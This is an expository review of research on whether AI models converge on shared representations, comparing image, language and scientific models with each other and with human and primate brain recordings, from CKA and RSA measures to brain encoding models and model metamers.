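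The researchers traced the agreement between one image model and one language model mostly to three directions of variation, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 when computed from those three directions alone and 0.55 when computed from all of them. Pairs of image models agreed about the remaining directions, as did pairs of language models, so those directions were not noise. Longer captions increased agreement between image and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

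One result within single classes, where all the pictures show the same kind of thing, fits the account less well. Agreement between image and language models there reached 77 to 85% of the image models' own ceiling in RSA. That is closer to the ceiling than for ImageNet as a whole, even though telling apart pictures in one class seems to require the finest detail. The two kinds of model evidently share some detail as well as categories. They disagree more when RSA ranks every distance in the collection together, including those between unrelated things.

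### Whether the trend continues in newer models

The original trend came from models released up to early 2024. To see whether it continued, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating neighbour score to performance on a benchmark for 19 language models from the original study. They then used the line to predict the neighbour scores of 36 newer models, the latest from 2025.

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than using the newer models' average every time. On four benchmarks of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, so the line predicted worse than the average did. Models that were much better at reasoning were no more similar to image models. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued. With calibrated RSA or CKA in place of the neighbour score,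 the trend did not continue on any of the six benchmarks.

Newer models failed to follow the trend even without extra training after the text-prediction stage, so that training alone can't explain the departure. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the same image models throughout, four sizes of DINOv2, which learns without labels. They accept that a fixed image model can itself cap the score, so the language models may have levelled off because DINOv2 had nothing more for them to match. The original trend line also fit some results loosely. For arithmetic, it accounted for only about a third of the variation among the models used to produce it.

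The plateau therefore counts against the simple prediction that any gain in a language model's ability brings it closer to image models. It doesn't rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve together.

### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models offer a test that involves less human description. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others read the positions of its atoms in space. The two types' representations of small molecules were more alike than those of image and language models are. Here the string and the positions carry much the same information, because the string describes how the atoms are connected and the molecules were close to their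 most stable shapes.

Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate a model was, the more its last hidden layer resembled that of the most accurate model. This is the kind of convergence Huh and colleagues meant. But the models all predict the same quantity, and the last hidden layer is close to the output, where similarity between accurate models may be almost unavoidable.

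The result changed with unfamiliar inputs. Most of the models that read atomic positions had been trained on one large collection of materials. On structures from that collection, strong models had similar representations, while weak models' representations differed from one another. On molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information. These representations matched less well on which molecules were close neighbours, but by global measures they were more alike than on the familiar materials.

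Models can therefore score as highly similar because they fail to tell the same things apart. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a comparable result in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Similarity is evidence of a shared concept only if there is also evidence that the models represent the relevant differences between inputs.

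### Translating one model's representations into another's

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to convert one representation into another, rather than only score their similarity. They worked with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that certain models produce for whole passages so that software can search for passages with similar meanings.

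Their translator, vec2vec, is trained on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, so it has no matched pairs to learn from. It learns to map both sets into a common space and out again. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to produce embeddings that they misclassify. Translating an embedding there and back must also return the original, and the translation must preserve how similar the passages are to each other. The method can work only if the two models arrange their passages in much the same shape.

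For 82 to 100% of new passages, depending on the pair of models, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other among as many as 8,192 candidates. Three of the models were built on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched in 99 to 100% of cases without translation, presumably because they started from the same weights. The results are more impressive for pairs built on different language models, because almost none of their embeddings matched before translation and 82 to 100% matched after it.

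The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages. On tweets, most model pairs matched translated embeddings to the right text more than 90% of the time. On hospital records, many pairs with different underlying models did far worse, one of them matching only 1% correctly. For another of these pairs, translated embeddings were as close in direction to the correct ones as they had been for tweets, with an average cosine of 0.85 (1 means the same direction), but the share of correct matches fell from 95% to 8%. Hospital records probably resemble each other so much that a translated embedding can be close to the right record and still be closer to a wrong one. Since the translators had no training on such records, the errors may come from the translation rather than from the models' own representations.

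This is strong evidence that text models share a good deal of structure, but it supports a narrower claim than the Platonic one. Jha and colleagues state their version of the hypothesis only for models with the same training objective and the same kind of data. They also compare models at a single point in time and do not test whether better models are easier to translate between.

### How much common training explains

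Models trained on the same data may agree because they have picked up the same quirks in it. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that agreement between models trained on different datasets is therefore better evidence that they have learned about the world. Agreement between image models and language models is even stronger evidence of this.

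Even so, images and text are not independent records of the world, because people write the captions and decide what to photograph. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the Koepke paper who has advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He said that much of what people see is hard to describe, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement about broad categories.

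Overlapping data could also produce the upward trend. A better language model captures more of the patterns in what people write. If people's interests shape both their captions and their photographs, such a model will resemble an image model more closely, even if neither is approaching a representation that any learner would reach.

How alike models appear also depends on the test items. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much image models agree about each picture, and shows that selecting pictures by this measure changes how alike image and language models appear. A single collection of pictures therefore can't establish how alike two models are in general.

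Shared design is another possible cause, since most current models are transformers. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that untrained language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. It attributes much of the similarity between trained models to their common architecture, and the rest to the common statistics of their data.

That inference is shaky. Gröger and colleagues gave identical inputs to unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with the networks' width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Unless the 0.864 was corrected for this effect, some of it may be an artefact. A random network may also preserve similarities already in its input, such as two sentences sharing most of their words. Training then replaces these with learned similarities, so the likeness between trained models need not be left over from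 before training.

Among the scientific models, training data mattered more than architecture. Two versions of a model called MACE had very similar architectures, but the one trained on small molecules represented matter differently from the one trained on materials. The small-molecule version also differed from nearly all the other materials models that read atomic positions.

Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit available computer chips, and that both habits could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. It also argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain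 the likeness, because representations depend on the input too.

Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, answered critics in general terms in Quanta Magazine in January 2026, before either re-test appeared. He thinks image and language models align because their data are "shadows of the same world", and that common features explain more than differences do. He also accepted that the matter is far from settled and that no single paper could settle it. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly. In April 2026, the month their paper came out, Isola's website listed new work on training models with unpaired images and text, but no written reply to the re-tests.

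Isola's explanation and the common-training explanation predict different results only for data that people did not select or describe. The scientific models provide the closest test of this, because many learn from physical simulations rather than human descriptions. They became more alike as they improved, but most of the models compared had also learned from the same collection of materials. On unfamiliar molecules, where shared knowledge of physics should have helped most, their representations were alike mainly in containing very little information.

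## How well language models predict brain activity, and why

Huh and colleagues suggested in passing that brains may be converging on the same representation of the world as AI models. For language models, most of the evidence comes from encoding models, which are linear maps that predict brain recordings from a model's representations. These maps predict better than chance in many studies and several languages. Researchers disagree about which features of the text and of the brain's response to it explain why the predictions succeed.

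### From a story to a brain score

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The 49 English listeners heard a 94-minute audiobook in nine parts and answered four questions about the story after each part. As they listened, the scanner covered the whole brain every two seconds, measuring blood oxygen, which lags several seconds behind neural activity. The researchers corrected for head movement and slow drifts, then averaged the signal within each of 416 brain regions. This gave 416 series of about 2,800 values for each listener.

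They also gave the text of the story, one sentence at a time, to multilingual BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Each layer produced 768 numbers for every word. The researchers aligned these numbers with the moment the listener heard the word and spread them over the following seconds in the shape of a typical blood response. This gave each layer 768 time series with one value every two seconds, matching the timing of the scans.

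For each brain region, the researchers fitted a linear map on eight of the story's nine parts to predict the region's signal as a weighted sum of the 768 series. They then used the map to predict the signal during the ninth part and correlated this prediction with the recording. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and averaged the nine correlations to get the brain score for one layer, one region and one listener.

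The scores were small but reliably above zero across much of the brain. No average over a large brain network exceeded 0.038. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 0.172 for the same model and the same set of English recordings, with a noise ceiling of 0.251, but it looked only at language regions and processed the data differently. Because scores can differ this much between analyses, it makes sense to compare them only within a single analysis.

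### The first positive results

One of the best-known early results comes from Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), who scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored best and, on one dataset, explained all the variance that the noise in the data allowed. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

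Caucheteux and King (2022) found that a model's middle layers predict brain activity best. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used electrode recordings to compare static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, with contextual representations, which change with the surrounding text. Contextual representations from GPT-2 predicted activity at more electrodes, but static vectors still predicted it at many.

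### Sentence length, position and single words

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing on one in which people read short passages, mostly of four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had assigned these sentences to the training and test sets at random. Brain signals drift slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. If the first and third sentences of a passage are in the training set and the second is in the test set, an encoding model can do well just by predicting similar activity for all three.

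To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a set of features that contained no language, only which passage a scan came from and which other scans were close to it in time. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the dataset's first experiment and 63% in its second. When the researchers kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best.

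The remaining analyses kept passages together. Two features, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, accounted for 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. A network with random weights can encode both. One step in each layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so summing the representations of a sentence's words gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The model also adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, so sentences in the same position share those numbers even when they are random.

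For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added features one kind at a time.

| Features in the simpler model | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| The same plus static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| The same plus word senses (a computer mouse or a rodent) | 86% | 93% |
| The same plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

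The word vectors in the table included some information from context, because the researchers had replaced each pronoun with the noun it stood for. Another set of static vectors did about as well without this replacement (85% and 90%).

This weakens the claim that brains and language models process sentences in the same way, but it does less to weaken the claim that they share concepts. Static vectors place words with similar uses close together, so they probably improve the prediction partly by capturing word meaning. They may also encode simpler properties, such as word frequency, which the analysis did not separate from meaning.

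The other two datasets gave even less support. In electrode recordings of people reading isolated eight-word sentences, the position of each word accounted for 82% of what the trained model explained. Activity that builds up over a sentence may reflect the construction of its meaning, so position isn't necessarily a confound. In recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance when stories weren't split between the training and test data.

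All three datasets are small by current standards. In the passage-reading data, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variance in held-out scans. Feghhi and colleagues accept that complex features might have a much larger advantage over simple ones in datasets with many hours of recording per person.

### What context adds

The *Little Prince* recordings provide more data per person, and Yang and colleagues held out whole parts of the story. Even so, static vectors predicted brain activity as well as multilingual BERT did, or slightly better, in all three languages.

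That comparison involves two separately trained models, which differ in much more than their use of context. A fairer test compares BERT's input layer, which has no context, with its last layer. The last layer predicted better, and in 46 of the 416 regions it explained variance that the input layer could not. The input layer explained no variance beyond what the last layer explained in any region. Context therefore improves prediction, although the 46 regions weren't specifically those known for handling context. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and this and the story's simple grammar may have kept the benefit of context small.

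The study also tested some earlier reports that shallow layers best predict sensory regions and deep layers best predict regions for higher-level comprehension, as if the model and the brain processed language in the same order. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. For most pairs of layers, both layers predicted most regions about equally well, even though their representations, as measured by CKA, differed more the further apart the layers were. Information preserved from layer to layer, such as the meanings of individual words, would produce this pattern.

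The brain regions that BERT predicted overlapped a great deal across the three languages. But models do not fit speakers of all languages equally well. Guo and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B, trained on text that was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design trained on text that was about 55% Chinese. The table gives their scores in language regions as fractions of the noise ceiling.

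| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because both models were tested on the same recordings, while a different laboratory scanned each language group. For English and Chinese listeners, the model trained mostly on their language did better. LLaMA-2-7B also did better for French listeners, although neither model was trained mostly on French.

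The story has the same plot in every translation, so if the match depended only on language-independent concepts, it is hard to see why the two models would swap ranks. This could still happen if a model processes the story less well in its weaker language. XLM-R, which was trained on many languages, scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for all three groups. Under either explanation, a high brain score depends partly on a model's training text.

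### Whether the match depends on language

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether any trained transformer could predict brain activity. Three control models had been trained to fill gaps in protein sequences, as BERT is trained to fill gaps in text. Given the sentences from the passage-reading dataset, the protein models reached at most 0.03 of the noise ceiling, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model and 0.65 for the best.

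These scores show that the architecture and the gap-filling task are not enough on their own. They are weaker evidence that the text models match the brain in meaning. A protein model's vocabulary is amino acids, so it may barely distinguish one English sentence from another. Parra also does not report whether the data split kept sentences from the same passage together, which can decide the result on this dataset. Removing the text models' information about word position lowered some scores by as much as 0.4. Parra attributes the drop to lost sentence structure, but position also predicts brain activity for the simpler reasons that Feghhi and colleagues identified.

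In most people the left hemisphere is dominant for language, yet early encoding studies predicted activity in both hemispheres about equally well. Larger and better models predict the left hemisphere more accurately than the right. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) examines why. The researchers took ten snapshots of the model OLMo-2 7B during training, after it had processed between one billion and about four trillion word fragments. At each point they compared the left-right difference with the model's performance on a range of tests.

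Their tests follow the distinction Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) draw between formal and functional linguistic competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" is acceptable and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" is not. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which draws on reasoning and general knowledge.

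The left-right difference rose abruptly after about ten billion word fragments of training. Over the same period, the model got better at preferring and writing grammatical sentences. Its scores on arithmetic, school science questions and commonsense reasoning followed different curves. Two other models showed the same pattern. In French and Chinese, which OLMo-2 had seen much less of, grammatical ability and the left-right difference both developed later and more slowly than in English.

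A difference between hemispheres is harder to produce by accident than a high score, because anything that improves prediction equally on both sides cancels out. Still, the evidence is only that the asymmetry and the model's grammar develop at the same time, and many other abilities change during training. Learning grammar would also explain only the asymmetry, since the overall brain score started to rise before the model learned grammar.

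Mahowald and colleagues report that formal and functional competence rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. If that is right, a close match with the brain's language regions may mainly show that a model knows the language, while knowing what words mean in the world would depend more on other regions. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against taking this conclusion too far. They cite Kauf and colleagues (2024), who found that changing a sentence's content words affected the match more than changing its word order. Kauf and colleagues split the passage-reading data randomly, but word vectors also play a larger role than sentence structure in Feghhi and colleagues' table, which avoids this problem.

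### How the match changes during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues presented the fullest study of how brain scores change during training at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier summarise it as showing that brain scores rise first, then formal competence, and functional competence only later. According to an account in the magazine Foom, the match with the brain's language network peaks fairly early, and further training makes the models more capable without improving the match.

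This doesn't fit well with the idea that models become steadily more brain-like as they improve. The study's title, *From Language to Cognition: How LLMs Outgrow the Human Language Network*, suggests one explanation. The language network handles only part of what a model eventually learns, so later gains in reasoning may not make the model more similar to that network. They could still make it more similar to other parts of the brain. AlKhamissi told Foom that models' similarity to the brain is "probably" still improving, but that the researchers were not completely sure.

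### Twenty-five studies and the Platonic hypothesis

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 to test the Platonic hypothesis. They reasoned that if models and brains approach the same representation, whatever makes models converge with each other should also bring them closer to brains. Larger models should therefore match brains better than smaller ones, as should models trained on more tasks or on more kinds of input, such as images as well as text.

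One large study found that prediction improved with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and two others also found that larger models did better. But larger models have wider layers, which give a linear map more inputs. When Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed.

The evidence on tasks is similarly mixed. One study of 25 models found that training on many kinds of instruction improved the match with brain activity by 6% on average. Another found no significant benefit among models of equal size. The prediction about inputs has more consistent support. Models that combined text with images, or video with sound, usually predicted brain activity better than models with one kind of input, though in one study this held for language and social regions but not visual ones.

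López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally, but not uniformly, support the hypothesis. They judged each study's agreement qualitatively and did not pool effect sizes. Some of the studies also split the passage-reading data at random, which is a weakness. Feghhi and colleagues' list of such studies includes the one behind the 6% figure and another that found 100 million words of training were enough for a near-maximal match. Of the 25 studies, 22 used encoding models, which hardly penalise an AI model for features that the brain lacks. A larger or more broadly trained model can therefore predict brain activity better because it contains more features, even if it is no more brain-like overall.

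### How alike people's brains are

The Platonic hypothesis also requires brains to resemble each other. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested this in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* by adapting the method that Jha and colleagues had used to translate between text models. They used brain recordings from eight people who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of which the others never saw.

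A program learned, separately for each person, to reduce the brain's response to a picture to a short list of numbers that stayed stable when the person saw the same picture again. The researchers then looked for a rotation that would align one person's arrangement of pictures with another's. The search used only the shapes of the two arrangements, because the two people had no pictures in common in the training data.

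They tested the rotations on 515 pictures that all eight people had seen. After rotation, one person's response to a picture was closest to the other person's response to the same picture 78% of the time. The correct picture ranked 2.7th on average, compared with 258th for guessing. Learning the rotations from matched pictures improved these figures only to 88% and about 1.7.

A rotation preserves every distance, so this likeness is much stricter than an encoding model requires. It holds for pictures, not language, and for representations from which the program has discarded whatever varied between viewings. The researchers also mapped each person's brain responses onto a language model's representations, presumably of the pictures' captions, and used these as a common space. The right picture then came first 35% of the time and ranked 7.9th on average. This was far above chance, but using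 the people's own shared geometry worked considerably better.

### An audit with stricter controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, judged language models by several such standards at once. To pass, a model's representations had to predict brain activity better than demanding controls and relate to the recording sites as brain signals do. They also had to lose the right predictions when a particular kind of information was missing, and come close to the agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons met any of these requirements.

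This is the most negative result in the field, but there are good reasons not to rely on it heavily. Jia, the sole author, used preprocessed recordings and stored model features. The six models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. One dataset of magnetic signals from the brain supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons.

The controls were also unusually hard to beat. Each model had to outscore the best of eight alternatives, and the highest of eight noisy scores will often be high by luck. Some alternatives also kept much of the language in place. One swapped the labels of the model's layers, which may change little if all the layers predict brain activity about equally well, as Yang and colleagues found.

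Only 35 of 414 preliminary model scores were above zero, even before any comparison with the controls, so the analysis had largely failed to find the predictive success that other studies report. Jia also tested whether the analysis could detect known signals. It detected an artificial signal planted in the data and, in one dataset, the similarity between repeated recordings of brains. In another dataset, it did not detect the similarity between different people's brains. The audit is good evidence that a positive score is not enough, but weak evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common.

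### Changing the model to see what matters

All the results so far are correlations, and two systems can carry correlated information for unrelated reasons. Researchers can learn more by removing a particular kind of information from a model and measuring how well it then predicts brain activity.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives an example. Language models that have only processed text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters will predict activity in a region that tracks sounds. When Toneva's group located and disrupted a text model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

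*Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), which Toneva co-wrote, reports less complete losses. For early auditory regions, removing a simple count of words cut the prediction by more than 25% in both text and speech models, and information about speech sounds mattered most. According to López-Cardona and colleagues' summary, text models' predictions of later language regions reflected meaning, while speech models predicted those regions poorly once simple sound features were removed.

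In their whole-brain maps from *The Little Prince*, Yang and colleagues found the highest scores in the primary auditory cortex, although BERT had received only text. These findings suggest that word length could explain much of that success. The best-predicted part of the brain may therefore be one of the least informative about concepts. Toneva adds that researchers caught the error only because they already understood the auditory cortex fairly well, and that similar correlations could go unnoticed in less familiar regions.

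Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, asked what happens to a model's language abilities when it can no longer predict brain activity. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, with fMRI recordings of people reading either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories. They trained the models further with a component added to predict the recordings from each model's representations. This training changed the model so that the component would fail, while preserving the model's ability to predict words in the same texts.

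A control model went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove. The researchers then compared each pair of models on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, word structure, discourse and reasoning. They included a pair only if the first model predicted the brain significantly worse than the control and the two predicted words equally well. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, pairs met both conditions for six of the eight readers.

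Overall, the models whose match with the brain had been removed did significantly worse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama, just short of significant for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 with the other stories, where the removal had worked less well. Averaged over all the models, the differences within individual areas such as grammar or reasoning were not significant.

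This is better evidence of a connection than a correlation between brain scores and ability, because the researchers changed the brain scores and observed the effect on ability. Merlin and Toneva conclude that matching the brain is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tasks. That information might be word meaning or simply word length.

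Another problem is that the control model may have lost less information overall, because shuffled images leave the training nothing consistent to remove. A comparison with a model that had lost an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain would show whether the match with the brain specifically matters.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better. These brain-tuned models beat the control in every setting, and beat the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings. Toneva reports that brain-tuned speech models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, using features that go beyond word length. Other results are weaker. One study in López-Cardona and colleagues' review found that tuning on brain data did not consistently improve either the match with the brain or performance on moral reasoning, and another found only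 small and inconsistent gains for multilingual models.

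## Vision models compared with the primate visual system

Researchers have gathered both kinds of evidence on the same kinds of image model, by comparing the models with brain recordings and by searching for changes to an image that a model ignores and a person doesn't, or the reverse. Much of the brain data comes from macaque monkeys, because electrodes in their brains give a sharper signal than a scan. The recordings follow the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that identifies objects. It starts with V1, which handles basic visual information, continues through V2 and V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to more complex features.

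Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recount that Yamins and colleagues found the first strong likeness between networks trained to recognise objects and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex: the networks' units responded to images much as IT neurons do. This was about a year after AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current boom in AI. For some years afterwards, better classifiers were also better models of IT, and it seemed that progress in AI would also explain biological vision.

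### Two curves

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested whether scale alone would continue the trend. Many earlier comparisons used models that different groups had trained in different ways, which made the effect of size hard to isolate, so they trained more than 600 models themselves. The designs ranged from convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, to vision transformers. Each model was trained on images from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects people encounter. The amount of training data ranged from one image per category to the full collection.

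The researchers measured neural alignment with Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks. The V4 and IT data cover 2,560 images and 256 electrodes. The V1 and V2 data cover 315 images of textures and 205 neurons.

The behavioural benchmark covers only core object recognition, which means recognising an object quickly despite changes in how it appears. The researchers train a simple classifier on a model's representations of 2,160 labelled images, apply it to 240 new ones, and score the model by how closely its pattern of confusions correlates with that of primates. A perfect score would show that the model sorts these images as primates do, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it knows what the objects are for or how they relate to each other.

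With each score divided by its highest possible value, the fitted curves are:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 / C^0.16

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 / C^0.06

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. As C grows, the last term of each formula shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.48 for the brain and 1 for behaviour. The formulas give these values:

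| Training operations | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10³² | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The models' behaviour was still becoming more primate-like when their brain scores had nearly stopped rising. The predicted limit of 1 for behaviour is much less certain. Each halving of the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so even the largest models were far from that limit. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

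The plateau in neural alignment appears robust, since different designs eventually reached similar levels and networks that learned without labels also levelled off. Some of the neural score does not come from learning, because convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well with their initial random weights. Extra computation improved the match to behaviour most, followed by the match to IT, V4, V2 and V1. Training therefore made the most difference in the later visual areas, where similarity is more likely to involve objects than edges.

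Behavioural alignment closely followed accuracy. Linsley and colleagues report that, in the studies they review, the models' remaining errors have also become more like people's, so the resemblance between better models and primates isn't due only to both making few mistakes.

### Plateau or decline

Linsley and colleagues report that, on Brain-Score, models predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, at which point they explained about half of the variance in those responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models predicted the responses less well.

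Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score, and submissions often include little information about how the model was made. The researchers therefore ran a second test on hundreds of models from a standard public library, using recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. On a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, 111 of the models had human-level accuracy and four did better than people. The trend reversed here too. EVA-02, one of the four, is from 2023 but matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match to the brain among the less accurate models, but no feature of design or training that the researchers examined explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

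The trend lines call for some caution because they run through models on the Pareto frontier, which usually means models that no other model beats on both accuracy and brain fit. Any frontier model more accurate than the best-fitting one must fit the brain less well, so the line has to slope down after its peak. The informative result is that the peak comes at a middling level of accuracy and that none of the most accurate models fits the brain as well as the best-fitting one.

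The two studies also cover different models. Gokce and Schrimpf used standard training methods and mostly datasets of one or two million images. Many of Linsley and colleagues' most accurate models were first trained on much larger datasets, some taken from the internet. Brain fit could level off with more of the same training but fall when developers change the training to gain the last points of accuracy. Neither study supports the original hope that brain fit would keep rising with accuracy.

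The choice of layer can also hide an improvement. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports on neural decoding, in which a program uses a person's brain activity to identify the picture they are looking at. Larger models often did worse when the program matched brain activity to their final layer, but consistently better when it used their best intermediate layer. A result for one layer therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole model. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the decline on Brain-Score, though, because Brain-Score already uses each model's best-fitting layer.

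*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision models with human brain scans. Under linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all regions. Very different models had effectively equal scores, so the ranking could not show which was most brain-like. A score of 0.48 on monkey electrode recordings is compatible with a full score on human scans, because a scan combines the activity of many neurons that electrodes can separate. The paper also examines how a model's match varies from one brain region to another, and by this stricter criterion the models fall short of real brains.

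### Which parts of an image models use

In an online game called ClickMe, people taught a virtual student to recognise objects by marking the parts of a photograph that helped identify each object. Linsley and colleagues collected these maps for a large share of ImageNet. For each model, they calculated how strongly every pixel affected its decision and correlated the resulting map with the human one.

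The best match came from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images (explained below), which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. The match dropped steeply in models more accurate than this one. Some relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks, like the classifier that attached the label "wolf" to snow. The human maps show what people believe is important, which may differ from what their visual systems use. But the maps were consistent between people, and the regions they marked were more useful for recognising the objects than regions that merely stand out.

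The researchers then trained models to classify ImageNet while also keeping their own maps close to the human ones, a method they call harmonization. The harmonized models' decisions and sensitivity to adversarial images became more like people's. The models also predicted IT activity significantly better. Since the training used only human clicks, this improvement in predicting monkey neurons suggests that the clicks contain information about how primates see. It also shows that neural networks can use more human-like features than they usually learn from ordinary training on internet images.

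These results concern classifiers. Current vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, make far fewer ordinary errors. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models from 2017 to 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 100 film scenes of complex social behaviour and 100 simpler photographs. The recent models described the scenes about as well as the best human describers, and almost never overlooked, misidentified or invented objects.

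The exception was that the models sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did. The researchers covered about a third of each picture, in three different positions, and measured how much each mask changed the description. They counted an error when the model's pattern of changes agreed with people's much less than people's patterns agreed with each other. Three masks per picture make a coarse test, but the difference is what one would expect if models reach human-level descriptions partly in a different way from people.

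### Images that only a model treats as the same

A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks identical to pure yellow light. The two lights are physically different, but they affect the eye's three kinds of colour sensor in the same way, so they are metamers for a person. The match shows which physical differences human colour vision discards.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for models, as follows.

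1. Give the model a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, and record the activity of one layer.
2. Start a second image as random noise and compare the activity it produces in that layer with the recorded activity.
3. Calculate how each pixel contributes to the difference, change all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.
4. Accept the result only if the two patterns of activity match far better than those of two random natural images, and the model assigns both images to the same class.

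Each layer works only on the output of the layers before it, so once one layer matches, every later layer matches too. If the model is insensitive only to changes that don't affect how people recognise objects, its metamer of a dog should still look like a dog to them. It needn't look identical to the original, because people can notice differences that don't affect recognition.

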